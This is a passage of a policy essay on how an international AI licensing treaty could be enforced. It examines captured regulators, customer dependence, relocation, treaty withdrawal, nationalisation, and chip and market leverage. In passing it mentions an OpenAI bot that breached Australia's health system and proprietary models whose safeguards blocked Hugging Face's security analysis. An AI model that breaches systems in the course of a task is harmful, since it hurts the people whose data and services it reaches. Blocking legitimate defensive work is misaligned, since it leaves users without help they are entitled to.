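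Under a direct licence, the international body could have ordered the ban itself and asked Washington to enforce it. Under sponsorship, Australia could also have brought a claim against the United States for supervising OpenAI badly. Under national licensing, an American regulator would have made the decision, and Australia would have had a right to complain. Under certification, Australia could have challenged the American certificate, but withdrawing that certificate would have punished Google and Anthropic along with OpenAI.

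The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would not have helped Australia in any of these ways.

### Regulators who give way

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan, would give national regulators enough independence from politics to shut down training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. Chinese regulators work under the direction of the Communist Party, so they lack that independence. They often enforce rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities, so a national champion may keep its licence until those priorities change.

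Local officials are also an obstacle, because their careers depend on growth and investment. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. Enforcement improved when Beijing bypassed the provinces and sent its own inspection teams. An AI laboratory that brings a city prestige and jobs could expect similar protection.

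China has shown that it can stop a powerful company. In November 2020 its regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. The central government has the means to enforce a treaty but might lack the will, and Washington could have the same problem. A treaty would do better to check that the regulator is competent and its findings are true than to demand that it be independent. China's civil nuclear industry offers some encouragement, since its regulators belong to the state and still work with visiting IAEA inspectors.

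American regulators are exposed to pressure too, from laboratories that already spend heavily on elections and can warn that any delay will help China.

### Customers who cannot do without the company

The more people use a company's models, the more harm withdrawing its licence would do. A government whose hospitals and tax office run on one developer's systems would be reluctant to support a shutdown, which lowers p. This gives the company an incentive to make itself indispensable abroad.

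Banking regulators face the same problem and have partly solved it. American officials closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and its depositors could withdraw their money the following Monday because a public agency had taken over the accounts. An AI regulator could likewise stop a company from training new models while another operator ran the existing ones under supervision. That would keep customers supplied unless the dangerous model was already in use, in which case they would have to lose access to it, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

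Customers may also switch to Chinese models. Hugging Face tried to use proprietary models to analyse the attack on its systems, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model, according to Business Standard. If an American company lost its licence, some of its foreign customers would do the same, and Washington would count that loss as part of V.

### Moving abroad and leaving the treaty

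A company that lost its licence could move to a country that would let it continue. The Metals Company did something similar when it applied to the US government for a seabed permit. In 2025 the AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, but it built its product on other companies' models and had little to move except people.

A frontier developer also needs a data centre. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the quickest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt centre is 12 months. The imaginary company Calder would not have to wait, because its chips are already in the Emirates. It would need only its engineers, a copy of its models and a willing government. The enforcement condition then applies to the Emirates. If they would gain 30 from Calder's arrival and lose 100 if Washington cut off their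 access to American chips, the threat of a cutoff works when p, the probability that Washington would carry it out, is above 0.3. Washington would be likely to carry it out if it wanted Calder stopped, but not if it had quietly welcomed the move.

A home state can also leave the treaty. Finke surveyed major arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mainly regulate how a state may withdraw, and some require it to explain the extraordinary events that led it to do so. For an AI agreement he recommends four months' notice, so that if an outsider bought enough chips to catch up, members would be free of the limits before it finished building.

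Four months is a short notice period for withdrawal. Finke notes that it falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so most require longer. A determined government could turn the cancellation of a company's licence into a four-month suspension. If the international body cancelled the licence on 1 March and the home state gave notice the same day, the state would have to keep the company shut until 1 July, after which it would have no further obligations to the other parties.

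Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not solve this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no provision on withdrawal generally gives no right to leave, unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a government that felt trapped might cheat, without giving other states the warning that an open withdrawal would. Finke expects violations to become more likely when an agreement leaves states too little flexibility.

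Finke thinks that if great powers had no technical means of halting one another's work, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter more while states expect to gain from trade. A treaty could give them another reason to comply by applying its trade restrictions to any state with unlicensed frontier developers, member or not, so that a state could not escape the restrictions by leaving.

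### Nationalisation

A government could take over a company to protect it from the licensing body. In the United States this would probably need an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. A government could get much of the same effect without buying any shares, by becoming the company's main customer and moving the work to secure military sites.

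After that, the licence holder is the state. The international body would be asking Washington to stop its own programme rather than discipline a private firm. V would rise because the work would now have military value and bring national prestige, and no rival company could replace it. Fines would move money from one public account to another. Employees with security clearances would find it harder to report a breach. The treaty would again divide states into two classes, those with a national laboratory and those without, whatever its text said about companies.

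In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart assumed that governments would be closely involved in future major AI projects and that the ones trying to deceive inspectors would be well-funded states.

A treaty could end a company's licence on any change of control, including a government takeover, and require the new owner to apply for another. A government could not then acquire the licence just by taking over the company. The rule would not stop a government that had already decided to ignore the treaty, and the threat of nationalisation could make the licensing body timid long before any takeover.

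### Chips and markets as leverage

The best reply to these doubts is that a company that loses its licence still needs chips and customers, and depends on other countries for both. American firms design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Scher and Thiergart also point out that if chips are concentrated in fewer countries, inspectors need the cooperation of fewer governments.

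Control over the supply of advanced chips gives strong leverage against a country in the Gulf or South-East Asia, as American export controls have shown. Washington has already used much of this leverage against China. Controls already in place no longer work as a threat, so the useful move would be to offer to relax them in return for compliance. That offer will lose value as Chinese chip factories improve. The penalty for the United States would be enormous if the Netherlands and Taiwan cut off supplies together, but Taiwan depends on American protection, so the probability of this is close to zero.

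Restricting market access is more promising there, because a foreign government can do it without asking Washington. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italy did this without a treaty or a licence. But OpenAI could make those changes easily, and it would have resisted an order to stop training its next model more strongly.

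Governments also have leverage over what the company wants to build. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the Medicare incident brought closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals and that the coming laws may tighten oversight of the sites. Regulators can act through the company's customers as well. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks. A bank supervisor could in principle go further and tell banks not to buy from an unlicensed developer.

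Market pressure of this kind works best when many countries apply it together. Australia has about 27 million people, and a company could give up its customers there with little loss. The EU has about 450 million, and a treaty rule barring all members from buying from unlicensed developers would put a large part of a company's foreign revenue at risk. The rule would have to take effect automatically when the licence ended. If each government had to decide separately, while its own hospitals and banks asked for exceptions, the company could reasonably wait for the first government to give in.
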